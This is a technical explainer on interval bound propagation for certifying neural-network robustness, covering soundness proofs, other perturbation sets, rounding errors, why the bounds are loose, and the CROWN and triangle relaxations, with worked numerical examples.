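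For the small network, the median error falls by 3.88 percentage points, or about 390 of the 10,000 test images. The middle halves of the two sets of runs do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For the large network, the median falls by only 0.29 points and the middle halves almost coincide. Ten runs are too few to distinguish such a small difference from ordinary variation between runs. With cross-entropy in place of softplus, both gains are smaller, at 0.73 points for the small network and 0.06 for the large one.

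Gowal and colleagues also observe that merging tends to make the results more consistent. In the softplus runs, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles shrinks from 0.89 to 0.27 points for the medium network but hardly changes for the other two sizes.

They attribute the smaller gains in larger networks to capacity, because a larger network's weights can adapt until even a crude bound is tight. According to the formula for the gain, merging makes little difference if the hidden units whose weights to the two logits have the same sign also have short intervals or small weights. For merging to make no difference whichever class is the true one, each hidden unit whose interval has positive length could have at most one positive and one negative weight in the last layer. Each such unit could then influence at most two of the ten logits. This would severely restrict a network with few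 hidden units, but in a network with many, different units can influence different pairs of classes.

The sizes of the networks fit this explanation. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, the conference version of the same work, lists 8,300 hidden units for the small network, 47,000 for the medium one and 230,000 for the large one on CIFAR-10 images. The last hidden layer has 100 units in the small network and 512 in the other two. The medium and large networks gain almost the same amount from merging, 0.28 and 0.29 points. The width of the last hidden layer may therefore matter more than the total size, but three networks that also differ in depth cannot settle this.

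## Why the bounds always hold, and how far the argument extends

For the small network, IBP gives lower bounds of 0.5 for d_1 and −0.5 for d_2, while the exact minima are 1 and 0.5. A short induction over the layers proves that IBP's lower bounds never exceed the exact minima, whatever the weights, ε or number of layers. The proof assumes little about the layers, so it also covers networks that take text as input, networks with learned activation functions, and perturbation sets other than the ℓ∞ ball. But it assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round their results.

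### The soundness theorem

Let g_1, …, g_N be the layers of the network, where each hidden layer includes its activation and g_N is the merged last layer, which outputs the logit differences. An input x' gives the values z_0 = x' and z_k = g_k(z_{k−1}), ending with z_N = d(x'). IBP computes a box B_k for each z_k. Suppose that

- B_0 contains the whole perturbation set, and
- each layer's rule is sound, meaning that g_k(z) lies in B_k whenever z lies in B_{k−1}.

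Then, for every x' in the perturbation set and every class i,

d_i(x') ≥ d^IBP_i,

where d^IBP_i is the lower end of the i-th interval of B_N.

To prove this, take any x' in the perturbation set. By the first assumption, z_0 lies in B_0. By the second, if z_{k−1} lies in B_{k−1}, then z_k lies in B_k. By induction, every z_k lies in its box, including z_N = d(x'), so d_i(x') is at least the lower end of the i-th interval.

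The inequality holds for every x' in the set, including the one where d_i is smallest. Hence d^IBP_i ≤ d*_i.

The rules for affine layers and activations return the smallest possible box, but the proof also holds for any larger box. If two sound methods give different intervals for the same unit, the proof still holds when only their overlap is kept, because the true value lies in both. Shrinking a box without such a justification breaks the induction, so later bounds are no longer guaranteed. Some training methods deliberately shrink boxes this way, so a sound verifier must certify the finished network separately.

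### What positive and negative bounds mean

Positive bounds for every wrong class therefore prove that the network is robust at x. Each bound is also a guaranteed minimum for its logit difference, so in the small network d_1 never falls below 0.5 on the perturbation set. The proof also covers every smaller ε, since the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. It does not cover inputs outside the larger ball, and robustness at another image needs a separate proof.

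The theorem holds for any choice of y. On a test set, y is the correct label, and a certificate shows that the network classifies every input in the ball correctly. For a new image with no label, one can set y to the network's own prediction. The certificate then shows only that the prediction is the same for every input in the ball, and that prediction may be wrong.

A negative bound does not determine whether a classifier is robust. The small network is robust despite its bound of −0.5 for d_2. For a linear classifier with d_2 = 2·x2 − 0.5 on the same input box, where x2 ranges from 0 to 1, IBP also returns −0.5, but this classifier is not robust because d_2 equals −0.5 when x2 = 0.

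A negative bound also does not provide an adversarial example. In the small network, the bound for d_2 is its value at the hidden-layer corner h1 = 0.5, h2 = 1.5. The only input in the box with h1 = 0.5 is (0.5, 0), which gives h2 = 0.5, so no input in the box produces that corner.

The share of test images that the network classifies correctly and IBP certifies is therefore a lower bound on the share that the network classifies correctly over the entire ball, and the share that the network still classifies correctly under an attack is an upper bound.

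### One sound rule per operation

Many networks branch, rejoin and multiply values that both depend on the input. The induction still works if we list each operation after the ones whose results it uses. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), a framework for proving theorems about neural networks, sets out the argument in this form. Each operation needs one sound rule, so a new architecture needs new rules only for its new operations.

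Residual connections, which add a layer's input z to its output g(z), need only the rule for sums. Both terms depend on z, but the bound is still sound. For example, if z lies in [0, 1] and g(z) = −z, the sum is always 0. The rule gives [0, 1] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 1], which is much too wide but contains 0.

#### Products

In an affine layer, fixed weights multiply uncertain values. Other layers multiply two uncertain values. An LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, multiplies its stored values by "gates" between 0 and 1 that depend on the text. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* gives the interval rule for this case. If a lies in [l_a, u_a] and b lies in [l_b, u_b], the ends of the interval for ab are the smallest and largest of

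l_a·l_b, l_a·u_b, u_a·l_b, u_a·u_b.

For a fixed b, the product ab is linear in a, so its extreme values occur at l_a or u_a. The same holds for b when a is fixed, so the minimum and maximum over both intervals are among the four corner products. For a gate in [0.2, 0.9] and a stored value in [−1, 2], these products are −0.2, 0.4, −0.9 and 1.8, so the result lies in [−0.9, 1.8].

A dot product of two uncertain vectors is a sum of products of their coordinates, so adding the products' lower bounds gives a lower bound on the dot product, and adding their upper bounds gives an upper bound. This interval would be exact if the coordinates of both vectors could all vary independently.

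#### Softmax and attention

Bounds on the logit differences are enough to certify a classifier's predictions, so no rule for bounding softmax is needed. But an attention layer applies softmax inside the network. It scores each word with a dot product, converts the scores to weights with softmax, and returns the weighted average of vectors that represent the words.

The softmax weight of word c rises with its own score and falls with every other score. If the score of word j lies in [l_j, u_j], the largest weight of word c is therefore

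exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ over j ≠ c of exp(l_j)).

Swapping l and u everywhere gives the smallest weight. Both values are attainable if the scores can vary independently, so each interval is the tightest possible for the box of scores.

Separate intervals for the attention weights don't capture the fact that the weights sum to 1. With three words whose scores all lie in [0, 1], each weight lies between about 0.155 and 0.576. If the attention layer averages three values that are all exactly 1, the result is always 1, but the rules for products and sums give an interval from about 0.47 to 1.73. The bound is sound, but propagating intervals through an attention layer can add uncertainty where none exists.

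#### Learned activation functions

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace the fixed activation with many learned functions of one variable, usually splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. Unit j of a layer computes

y_j = Σ_i φ_ij(x_i),

with a separate spline φ_ij for each connection. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *KAN-Robust-Bench*, give an interval rule for these layers. They take the minimum and maximum of each spline over the interval of its input and add them up over i. Because the coordinates of a box vary independently, this gives the exact range of y_j over the incoming box.

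A spline can rise and fall, so its values at the two ends of the interval are not enough to bound it. The cubic t³ − t is 0 at both t = −1 and t = 1, but between them it reaches about 0.38 and −0.38. For a cubic spline, one can check the ends of the interval, the points where pieces meet, and the points where the derivative is 0, of which each non-constant piece has at most two. Checking only a grid would not be sound, since the true minimum could lie between grid points.

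Meymani and Razavi-Far certify a prediction only if the lower bound on the true class's logit exceeds the upper bound on every other logit. This test bounds each logit separately. Merging can improve on it here too, by bounding the difference φ_jy − φ_ji for each hidden unit j instead of bounding the two splines separately. If the two splines have the same break points, their difference is another spline of the same kind, so finding its minimum is no harder.

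### Other perturbation sets

An attacker may face limits other than a maximum change per pixel. An ℓ2 ball contains every x' whose Euclidean distance from x is at most ε, which allows a large change to one pixel or small changes to many. An ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes. Neither is a box, but IBP can handle both because bounding the first layer's outputs requires only the smallest and largest values of linear functions on the perturbation set.

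Let w be the weight row of a neuron in the first layer. Moving the input from x to x + δ changes the pre-activation by w·δ. Hölder's inequality states that

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1,

and for every w some δ of each length makes the two sides equal. The norm ‖·‖_q is the dual of ‖·‖_p. The pre-activation's exact range over the ℓp ball is therefore

w·x + b ± ε‖w‖_q.

For p = ∞, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which gives the familiar rule. For p = 2, it is the Euclidean length of w, and for p = 1, it is the largest absolute weight. IBP continues as before from the first activation on.

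In the small network, the weight rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1). With ε = 0.5 throughout, the choice of ball has a large effect:

| Perturbation set | Dual norm of each row | First-layer radius | Bound on d_1 | Bound on d_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| ℓ2 ball | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| ℓ1 ball | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

IBP certifies the network for the ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls but not for the ℓ∞ ball, which contains both.

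One could also enclose the ℓ2 ball in the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius and start from that box. The resulting bounds are sound but loose when there are many inputs. For the earlier neuron with 784 input pixels, now with every weight equal to 0.05 or −0.05, and ε = 0.1, the box again gives a radius of 3.92, while the dual norm gives 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14, which is 28 times smaller. If pixels must also stay between 0 and 1, one can compute a second interval from the box of valid pixel values and keep the overlap of the two intervals.

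The dual norm helps only in the first layer. It gives the exact range of each neuron there separately, but the box around those ranges no longer reflects that the changes share a common budget. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can push either of two neurons to its limit, but usually not both at once.

### Word substitutions

Text needs a different kind of perturbation set, because words are discrete and can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Robin Jia and colleagues let an attacker replace every word of a text with a similar one. They used an existing list of up to eight neighbours per word, drawn from a space of word vectors that keeps words of opposite meaning apart. At test time, they also used a language model to exclude replacements that made the text too improbable. The number of possible texts is finite but very large,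 with a median of 10^31 and a maximum of 10^271 for film reviews in the IMDB dataset.

A network that reads text first turns each word into a vector, its embedding. For each position in the text, Jia and colleagues took the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all allowed words. In each coordinate, the box runs from the smallest value among these embeddings to the largest. Together, these boxes contain every allowed text, so the theorem applies. They also contain many points that belong to no word. For example, if two allowed words have the embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also includes (1, 0) and (0, 1).

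The stage at which the box is drawn affects how much accuracy can be certified. Jia and colleagues first passed each word's pre-trained embedding through a learned affine layer and a ReLU, then drew the box around the results. Because the words are still separate before the box is drawn, a program can transform each allowed word exactly, and training can arrange the results so that a box fits them well. When they drew the box around the original embeddings instead, or left out the learned layer, they could not get certified accuracy above 52.2% on development data.

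Giving similar words the same embedding would be a simpler way to guarantee robustness, but it fails because chains of similar words connect words with very different meanings. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would have to share one embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Jia and colleagues compared three ways of training. Standard training used only the original texts. Data augmentation added four randomly altered copies of each text. IBP training minimised a mixture of the ordinary loss and IBP's upper bound on the worst-case loss. The attack was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a collection of altered texts and repeatedly changes and combines them. The tests covered 1,000 IMDB reviews, which the network labels as positive or negative, and 9,824 SNLI sentence pairs, for which it decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does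 neither. In SNLI, the attacker could change only the second sentence.

| Task and network | Training | Correct under attack | Certified by IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | Standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional | Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, convolutional | IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, attention | Standard | 40.3% | 1.4% |
| SNLI, attention | Data augmentation | 70.8% | 1.4% |
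| SNLI, attention | IBP | 73.7% | 72.4% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns. For the IBP-trained networks, these columns are close enough to almost determine it. For the attention network trained with data augmentation, it could be anywhere from 1.4% to 70.8%. The negative bounds there may come from loose intervals, an attack that missed bad replacements, or both.

The convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 89% with standard training and 81% with IBP training. IBP also successfully trained an LSTM on IMDB, with 63.0% certified accuracy, although Jia and colleagues suspected that the LSTM's long chain of operations makes the intervals looser. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds for the convolutional network, while the attack took more than three hours.

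These networks were small by current standards, and Jia and colleagues left open whether IBP could give useful bounds for tasks such as translation. Their perturbation set also excludes inserted and deleted words. A limit on the number of replaced words would be easy to add in the first affine layer. For each position, one finds the replacement that lowers a neuron's value most. If the attacker may replace at most k words, the neuron's exact minimum is its original value minus the sum of the k largest reductions.

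### Intervals on weights

Intervals can also describe uncertain weights. An affine layer then multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain activations, so it needs the rule for products, but the induction is the same.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* uses this to protect a trained network from damage by later training. It computes a large region of weight values, for instance a box, in which every network meets a chosen requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. Any later update that leaves the region can then be moved back into it. Accuracy can be measured only on a finite sample, so a guarantee about average accuracy over all future data requires an extra step and holds with a stated probability.

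In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) bound the weights that a training run could produce if an attacker had altered some of the training data. Their proof uses induction over training steps as well as layers. If a box contains every weight vector possible before a step, sound rules for the gradient and the update give a box that contains every weight vector possible after it. The same approach covers removing or exchanging training examples, which matters for privacy.

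### Rounding errors

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers store numbers with a fixed number of binary digits and round after most operations. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. In double precision, both orders give 1. Rounding errors can occur both in the program that computes the bounds and in the network as it runs.

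By default, computers round to the nearest available number, which can raise a lower bound. If the exact lower bound is slightly negative, the program may compute a slightly positive one and certify a network that is not robust. The standard remedy is outward rounding, which always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The computed interval then contains the exact one, so the theorem holds for the network in real arithmetic.

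The deployed network is a different function, because it rounds too. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that outward-rounded bounds do not always contain its outputs. Their proof needs only a sum of constants for which the outward-rounded interval for one order of addition excludes the result the computer gets in another order. Parallel hardware may not add in a fixed order. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking neural network computations performed by other machines, lists scheduling and the fusing of operations among the reasons results vary.

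Szász and colleagues conclude that if the order, precision and rounding of the deployed network's operations are fixed and known, bounds that follow exactly the same operations do cover it. Merging the last layer breaks this condition, because the deployed network computes K logits and compares them without using the matrix W̃. The two computations agree in real arithmetic but can differ slightly after rounding. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) point out the same problem in verifiers that merge an always-active ReLU with the layer after it.

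A proven limit on the rounding error would also restore the guarantee. Suppose every deployed logit is within η of its exact value on the whole perturbation set. The difference between two logits can then be off by at most 2η, so the deployed network is robust if d^IBP_i, computed with outward rounding, is greater than 2η for every wrong class. Proving a value of η for the hardware and software in use is difficult. Guessing a small safety margin is not enough, and Jia and Rinard warn against it.

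They also showed that the problem occurs in practice. They took networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a complete verifier that did not account for rounding. They started from images they had adjusted to lie at the very edge of what the verifier could prove. For each of five common ways to compute convolutions, they found images that the network misclassified although the verifier had ruled this out.

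Loose bounds give some protection against such cases. CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on linear relaxations, certified 29 of 32 original MNIST images but none of the adjusted ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify images that close to the edge. IBP bounds are usually looser still, so the gap to the exact minimum often exceeds any rounding error. This protection is not guaranteed, and it disappears when an adversary also designs the network. Jia and Rinard constructed a network that CROWN wrongly certified. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or the order of the arithmetic. Every verifier they tested, including one that uses IBP for its initial bounds, wrongly certified some of these networks.

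Rounding is unlikely to overturn a certificate if the user trained the network and its bounds are well above zero. But if the network comes from an untrusted source, a certificate that ignores the arithmetic used in deployment offers little security. Both groups mention arithmetic with a limited set of evenly spaced values as an alternative, since it makes rounding errors easier to control or removes them.

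### Machine-checked proofs

Even with a correct theorem and careful rounding, the program may contain mistakes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier whose code has a computer-checked proof of correctness. The certifier relies on limits to how fast a network's outputs can change, rather than on intervals. While developing it, the researchers found soundness errors in both the design and the code of earlier certifiers.

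George and colleagues did similar work for interval bounds in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. Their system, TorchLean, represents a network as a graph of operations with a precise mathematical meaning. Execution and bound propagation both use this graph, which helps prevent a verifier from proving a property of the wrong network after a mistake in exporting it from one program to another. They prove that the interval rules for a core set of operations are sound, and soundness for the whole graph follows by induction.

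They also define single-precision arithmetic inside Lean, bit by bit, and prove that their interval operations on these numbers enclose the exact results. Users must separately test or justify the assumption that their processor or graphics card behaves like this definition. The bit-level arithmetic is also slow. In an experiment with a neural controller, one stage took about 1,212 seconds with it, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python code.

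For a benchmark of 30 robustness problems on MNIST networks, George and colleagues therefore used Lean's fast built-in numbers, whose rounding Lean's proof checker cannot examine. IBP proved none of the properties, while linear relaxations in the same framework proved 6.

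## Why the bounds are loose

A lower bound of minus infinity would also be sound, so soundness alone does not make a bound useful. In the small network, IBP's lower bounds of 0.5 for d_1 and −0.5 for d_2 are well below the exact minima of 1 and 0.5. The network reaches both minima at x = (0.5, 0). IBP's bounds are loose mainly because a box gives the range of each coordinate but not how the coordinates depend on one another.

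### Lost dependencies

The hidden units h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) share the same inputs, so they cannot vary independently. The IBP bound on d_2 = h1 − h2 + 0.5 uses h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 1.5, which would require x1 to be 0.5 and 1.5 at once. The bound on d_1 = h1 + h2 uses h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0, which also cannot occur together, because h1 = 0.5 requires x2 = 0, while h2 = 0 requires x2 to be at least x1, which is at least 0.5.

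The pairs (x1 + x2, x1 − x2) that the input box can produce form a tilted square with corners (0.5, 0.5), (1.5, 1.5), (2.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5). The smallest upright box around it has twice its area. The ReLU flattens the bottom corner onto the line h2 = 0, and the reachable points fill about 58% of the hidden box. The two corners that determine IBP's bounds, (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1.5), are both unreachable. This is typical, because a linear function has its minimum over a box at a corner, and dependent coordinates often make the corners unreachable.

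*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes two sources of error in interval arithmetic. The dependency problem arises when a variable occurs several times in a formula and interval arithmetic lets each occurrence vary independently. The wrapping effect is the accuracy lost when a box is used to enclose a set of another shape. Both occur in a layered network. IBP wraps the tilted square in a box, then computes the next layer's bounds as if h1 and h2 were independent, although both contain x1.

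Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of a continuous formula if every variable occurs only once. In a neural network, each input usually occurs many times. A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units each has 10,000 paths from every pixel to every logit difference. According to the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), interval methods usually return very loose bounds because they don't track dependencies among hidden units.

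### How the error accumulates

Let a and b each lie in [−1, 1], and let one layer compute

u = a + b, v = a − b.

Suppose a and b each lie in [−1, 1], and a layer computes u = a + b and v = a − b. IBP gives [−2, 2] for both, which is exact. The next layer computes (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2. These equal a and b, so their true range is [−1, 1], but IBP returns [−2, 2]. IBP bounds u and v separately, so it allows u = v = 2, even though u = 2 requires a = b = 1 and hence v = 0. The two layers together return their input unchanged, but IBP doubles the radius of the box. After ten such pairs of layers, the radius is 1,024 times too large.

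Layers with no activation between them can also be merged to tighten the bounds. *POLAR-Express* (2023), a method for checking systems that a neural network controls, multiplies the matrices of successive linear maps before computing an interval. In the example, the product is the identity matrix, so the interval is exact.

The growth can be much faster in high dimensions. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, analysed layers with random orthogonal matrices, a natural choice of initial weights for deep networks. These matrices rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. In n dimensions, one such layer tilts a box of radius 1, and the smallest axis-aligned box around the result has a radius of about √(2n/π), which is about 8 for n = 100. Adding layers barely changes the radius of that smallest box, because a product of orthogonal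 matrices is also orthogonal. But IBP multiplies the radius by about 8 at every layer, so after five layers it gives a radius of about 32,000 instead of 8.

### An exact formula for linear networks

A deep linear network is a network without activations, so its output is W_L ⋯ W_2·W_1·x, apart from biases. It can only represent linear functions, but IBP still processes it layer by layer, which makes the error easy to calculate. If ε is the vector of input radii, Mao and colleagues prove that

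exact output radius: |W_L ⋯ W_1|·ε

IBP output radius: |W_L| ⋯ |W_1|·ε.

This extends the two-layer formula that the merged last layer is based on. Both boxes are centred on the network's output at x, so they differ only in their radii. The 2026 revision of the paper also includes proofs in Lean.

As in the two-layer case, positive and negative paths from an input to an output can cancel in the exact radius but not in the IBP radius.

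Mao and colleagues define the tightness τ of an output as

τ = (width of the smallest box around the reachable outputs) / (width of the IBP box),

calculated separately for each coordinate. It lies between 0 and 1. For the small network, the true range of d_2 is [0.5, 2.5] and IBP returns [−0.5, 3], so τ = 2/3.5 ≈ 0.57. The ranges for d_1 are [1, 3] and [0.5, 4], which give the same τ.

Suppose the last layer of a linear network returns the logit differences. The exact minimum of d_i is then d_i(x) minus the exact radius, while the IBP bound is d_i(x) minus the IBP radius, which is the exact radius divided by τ. Both radii grow in proportion to ε, so the largest ε for which IBP can show that class i never overtakes the true class is τ times the largest ε for which this is true.

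A linear network has τ = 1 for every input box exactly when, for each input and output, no two paths between them have weight products of opposite sign. Networks without negative weights satisfy this condition, as do some others. The condition restricts which functions a two-layer network can compute. For example, suppose such a network has two inputs, two outputs and no zero weights. If raising the first input raises both outputs, and raising the second input raises the first output, then raising the second input must also raise the second output.

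This is because any hidden unit connects the two inputs to the two outputs through four paths. Multiplying the four path products together gives a positive number, since each of the unit's four weights occurs twice. If no paths may cancel, each input's overall effect on each output has the same sign as the path through this unit, so an even number of the four effects must be negative. In a network with d inputs and d outputs, the signs in one row and one column of the product matrix therefore determine all the others. With d = 10, 19 signs determine the other 81.

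### Tightness with random weights

Before training, weights are random and the paths cancel heavily. Mao and colleagues calculate τ for a linear network with one hidden layer of m units, with all weights drawn independently from Gaussian distributions with mean 0. They use the ratio of the average widths, which is

τ(m) = √π · Γ((m + 1)/2) / (m · Γ(m/2)) ≈ √(π/(2m)),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial.

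The 1/√m factor arises because positive and negative products mostly cancel in the true sum but not in IBP's. Each input is connected to each output by m paths. If the weights have variance 1, the absolute value of each path's product averages 2/π. IBP adds these absolute values, so its sum averages 2m/π, while the absolute value of the true sum averages only about √(2m/π). The second-to-last layer of CNN7, a popular seven-layer convolutional network, has a width of roughly 500. For m = 500, the averages are about 318 for IBP's sum and 18 for the true sum, and their ratio gives τ ≈ 0.056.

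| Hidden units m | τ(m) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.125 |
| 500 | 0.056 |

Merging the last layer does not change these values, because the difference between two independent Gaussian weights is also Gaussian.

Depth reduces τ much faster than width. For L layers whose narrowest hidden layer has m units, Mao and colleagues prove that τ is at most τ(m)^⌊L/2⌋. With six layers and m = 500, this limit is 0.056³, or about 0.00018. The proof groups the layers into pairs and leaves out any further reduction in τ between pairs, so the actual value may be lower. In the orthogonal networks of Krukowski and colleagues, every layer after the first divides τ by another √(2n/π). For n = 500 this factor is again about 18, so six layers would give a τ of less than one in a million.

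Smaller initial weights do not tighten the bounds relative to the true output range. Multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the exact width and the IBP width equally, so τ stays the same. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* uses initial weights that keep the IBP box from growing with depth, but they shrink the true range of the outputs by the same factor as the box.

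### From linear networks to ReLU networks

When every ReLU stays active or inactive throughout the ball, the network is affine there. We can then delete the inactive units, treat the active ones as linear, and apply the formula for linear networks. Mao and colleagues call the result local tightness. It depends on x, because different inputs activate different units, and it equals τ in the limit as ε approaches 0.

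At x = (1, 0.5), both ReLUs of the small network are active, so d_1 = 2·x1 and d_2 = 2·x2 + 0.5. Each difference has an exact radius of 2ε and an IBP radius of 4ε, so the local tightness is 0.5. The true τ equals this value for every ε up to 0.25, where the interval for x1 − x2 first touches 0. At ε = 0.5, the second ReLU is unstable and the true τ is 0.57. The ReLU cuts the length of the interval for h2 from 2 to 1.5, which shortens the IBP interval for each difference, while the length of each true range is still 4ε.

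The random-weight results carry over to ReLU networks with a small correction. With Gaussian weights, each ReLU is active with probability 1/2, so the network behaves like a linear one of half the width, and τ is larger by a factor of about √2 ≈ 1.414. In simulations on MNIST, Mao and colleagues found factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one. In untrained versions of CNN7 for CIFAR-10, τ fell as width and depth increased, as the linear theory predicts, both with and without ReLUs.

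For trained networks, local tightness only approximates the true τ, because some ReLUs are unstable at realistic values of ε. Mao and colleagues measured the error by computing τ with a mixed-integer programming solver. For a small convolutional network trained on MNIST at ε = 0.05, the average error was at most 0.5% for values of ε up to 0.05 and rose to 2.2% at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the average error stayed below 0.3% for a network trained on PGD examples, while local tightness was about 1.2% too high for an IBP-trained network. These networks were small and trained for robustness. According to Mao and colleagues, only about 1% of units are unstable in the networks and at the radii that researchers typically study. Errors could be larger in a network with many more unstable units.

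Trained weights are no longer random, so the values at initialisation do not apply to them. Training on IBP bounds can bring τ close to 1.

### The separate error at an unstable ReLU

For an unstable ReLU with input p in [l, u], the interval [0, u] for the output h is exact, but it omits how h depends on p. Together, the two intervals allow every pair (p, h) in a rectangle of width u − l and height u, but the true pairs lie on the bent line h = max(0, p).

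The triangle relaxation keeps part of this relation through three inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ p, h ≤ u·(p − l)/(u − l).

The smallest convex set that contains the graph of ReLU on [l, u] is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) proves that no convex relaxation of a single neuron can be tighter than such a set. For h2, with p = x1 − x2 in [−0.5, 1.5], the triangle has an area of 0.375, while the rectangle given by the interval bounds has an area of 3.

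In d_2 = h1 − h2 + 0.5, the unit h2 has a negative sign, so a lower bound on d_2 needs an upper limit on h2. The third inequality gives h2 ≤ 0.75·(x1 − x2) + 0.375. The first ReLU is always active, so h1 = x1 + x2 exactly. Therefore

d_2 ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.75·(x1 − x2) − 0.375 + 0.5 = 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 + 0.125.

The smallest value of the last expression on the input box is 0.25, at x = (0.5, 0). For d_1, the inequality h2 ≥ x1 − x2 gives d_1 ≥ 2·x1 ≥ 1.

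| Method | Bound on d_1 | Bound on d_2 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Triangle relaxation | 1 | 0.25 |
| Exact minimum | 1 | 0.5 |

Both bounds from the triangle relaxation are positive, so it proves that the network is robust. The IBP lower bound on d_2 is 1 below the true minimum, and keeping the dependencies removes 0.75 of this error. The remaining 0.25 comes from the unstable ReLU. At (0.5, 0) its output is 0.5, but the triangle allows 0.75.

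Splitting the problem at the unstable ReLU also separates the two errors. In the case x1 ≥ x2, where h2 = x1 − x2, the triangle shrinks to a line and the relaxation gives the exact minimum of 0.5. The split does not tighten the IBP bound on d_2, which remains −0.5 because the hidden intervals in this case are still [0.5, 2.5] and [0, 1.5].

More precise relaxations consider several inputs or neurons together. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja and Anderson, 2020) relates a ReLU's output to all the inputs of its neuron, rather than only to their weighted sum. For h2, this adds the inequality h2 ≤ x1 − 0.5·x2, which holds on the whole input box and gives d_2 ≥ 1.5·x2 + 0.5 ≥ 0.5, the exact minimum. A neuron with many inputs may need exponentially many such inequalities, but an algorithm can find a violated one in linear time and add inequalities only as needed. *Expressivity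 of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) describes multi-neuron relaxations, which constrain the inputs and outputs of several ReLUs jointly.

### How CROWN keeps dependencies

The full triangle relaxation requires a linear program for each logit difference. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced, needs only matrix products. It bounds each activation from below and above by one straight line each and works backwards from the output:

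1. Find an interval [l, u] for every pre-activation in the network.
2. Choose the two lines for each unstable ReLU. The upper one is the top side of the triangle. The lower one is h ≥ α·p, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN takes α = 1 if u > |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lines.
3. Write d_i as a linear function of the last hidden layer. Replace each unit that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each unit that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. The result is a lower bound on d_i that is linear in the pre-activations.
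4. Replace each pre-activation with its formula in terms of the layer before, and add up the coefficients of each unit.
5. Repeat the last two steps until only the inputs remain, then minimise the linear function over the input box.

An input's coefficients can cancel when they are added up. In d_2, x1 has a coefficient of 1 through h1 and −0.75 through h2, which sum to 0.25. IBP misses this cancellation because it allows x1 to lower h1 and raise h2 at the same time. For the small network, u = 1.5 and l = −0.5, so CROWN uses α = 1 and gets the same bounds as the triangle relaxation, 1 and 0.25.

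CROWN allows a free choice of α, while Fast-Lin, an earlier method, requires the two lines to be parallel. In the small network, Fast-Lin's lower line is h2 ≥ 0.75·(x1 − x2), and its bound on d_1 is 0.875 instead of 1. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, CROWN certified radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did. CROWN also works for sigmoid, tanh and other activations, using lines that suit their curves.

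Affine arithmetic tracks dependencies as it moves forward through the network. It writes each input as a centre plus a multiple of a symbol that can take any value between −1 and 1, for example x1 = 1 + 0.5·t1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5·t2. Affine layers combine these expressions exactly. The method replaces an unstable ReLU with a straight line plus a new symbol for the error. With a line of slope 0.75 for h2, it gives bounds of 0.875 and 0.25 in the small network, the same as Fast-Lin. The expressions grow longer with every unstable ReLU, so the amount of computation depends on the input. Krukowski and colleagues still recommend affine arithmetic over doubleton arithmetic, another technique for reducing the wrapping effect. The two gave similar bounds, but affine arithmetic was orders of magnitude faster on large networks.

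Most of CROWN's computation goes into its first step, finding tight intervals for the hidden units. The ordinary version treats every hidden unit as an output and runs the backward procedure from each. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* compares running times for a network with L layers, n units per layer and K classes. A forward pass takes time proportional to L·n², while CROWN takes time proportional to L·n²·(L·n + K). With five layers of 1,000 units and ten classes, the extra factor is about 5,000, compared with 2 for IBP. Products of convolutional layers are also inefficient on graphics cards. Zhang and colleagues reported that CROWN took about one minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons, which may be acceptable for a single certificate but not for every image at every step of training. CROWN-IBP avoids most of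 this computation by taking the hidden intervals from IBP.

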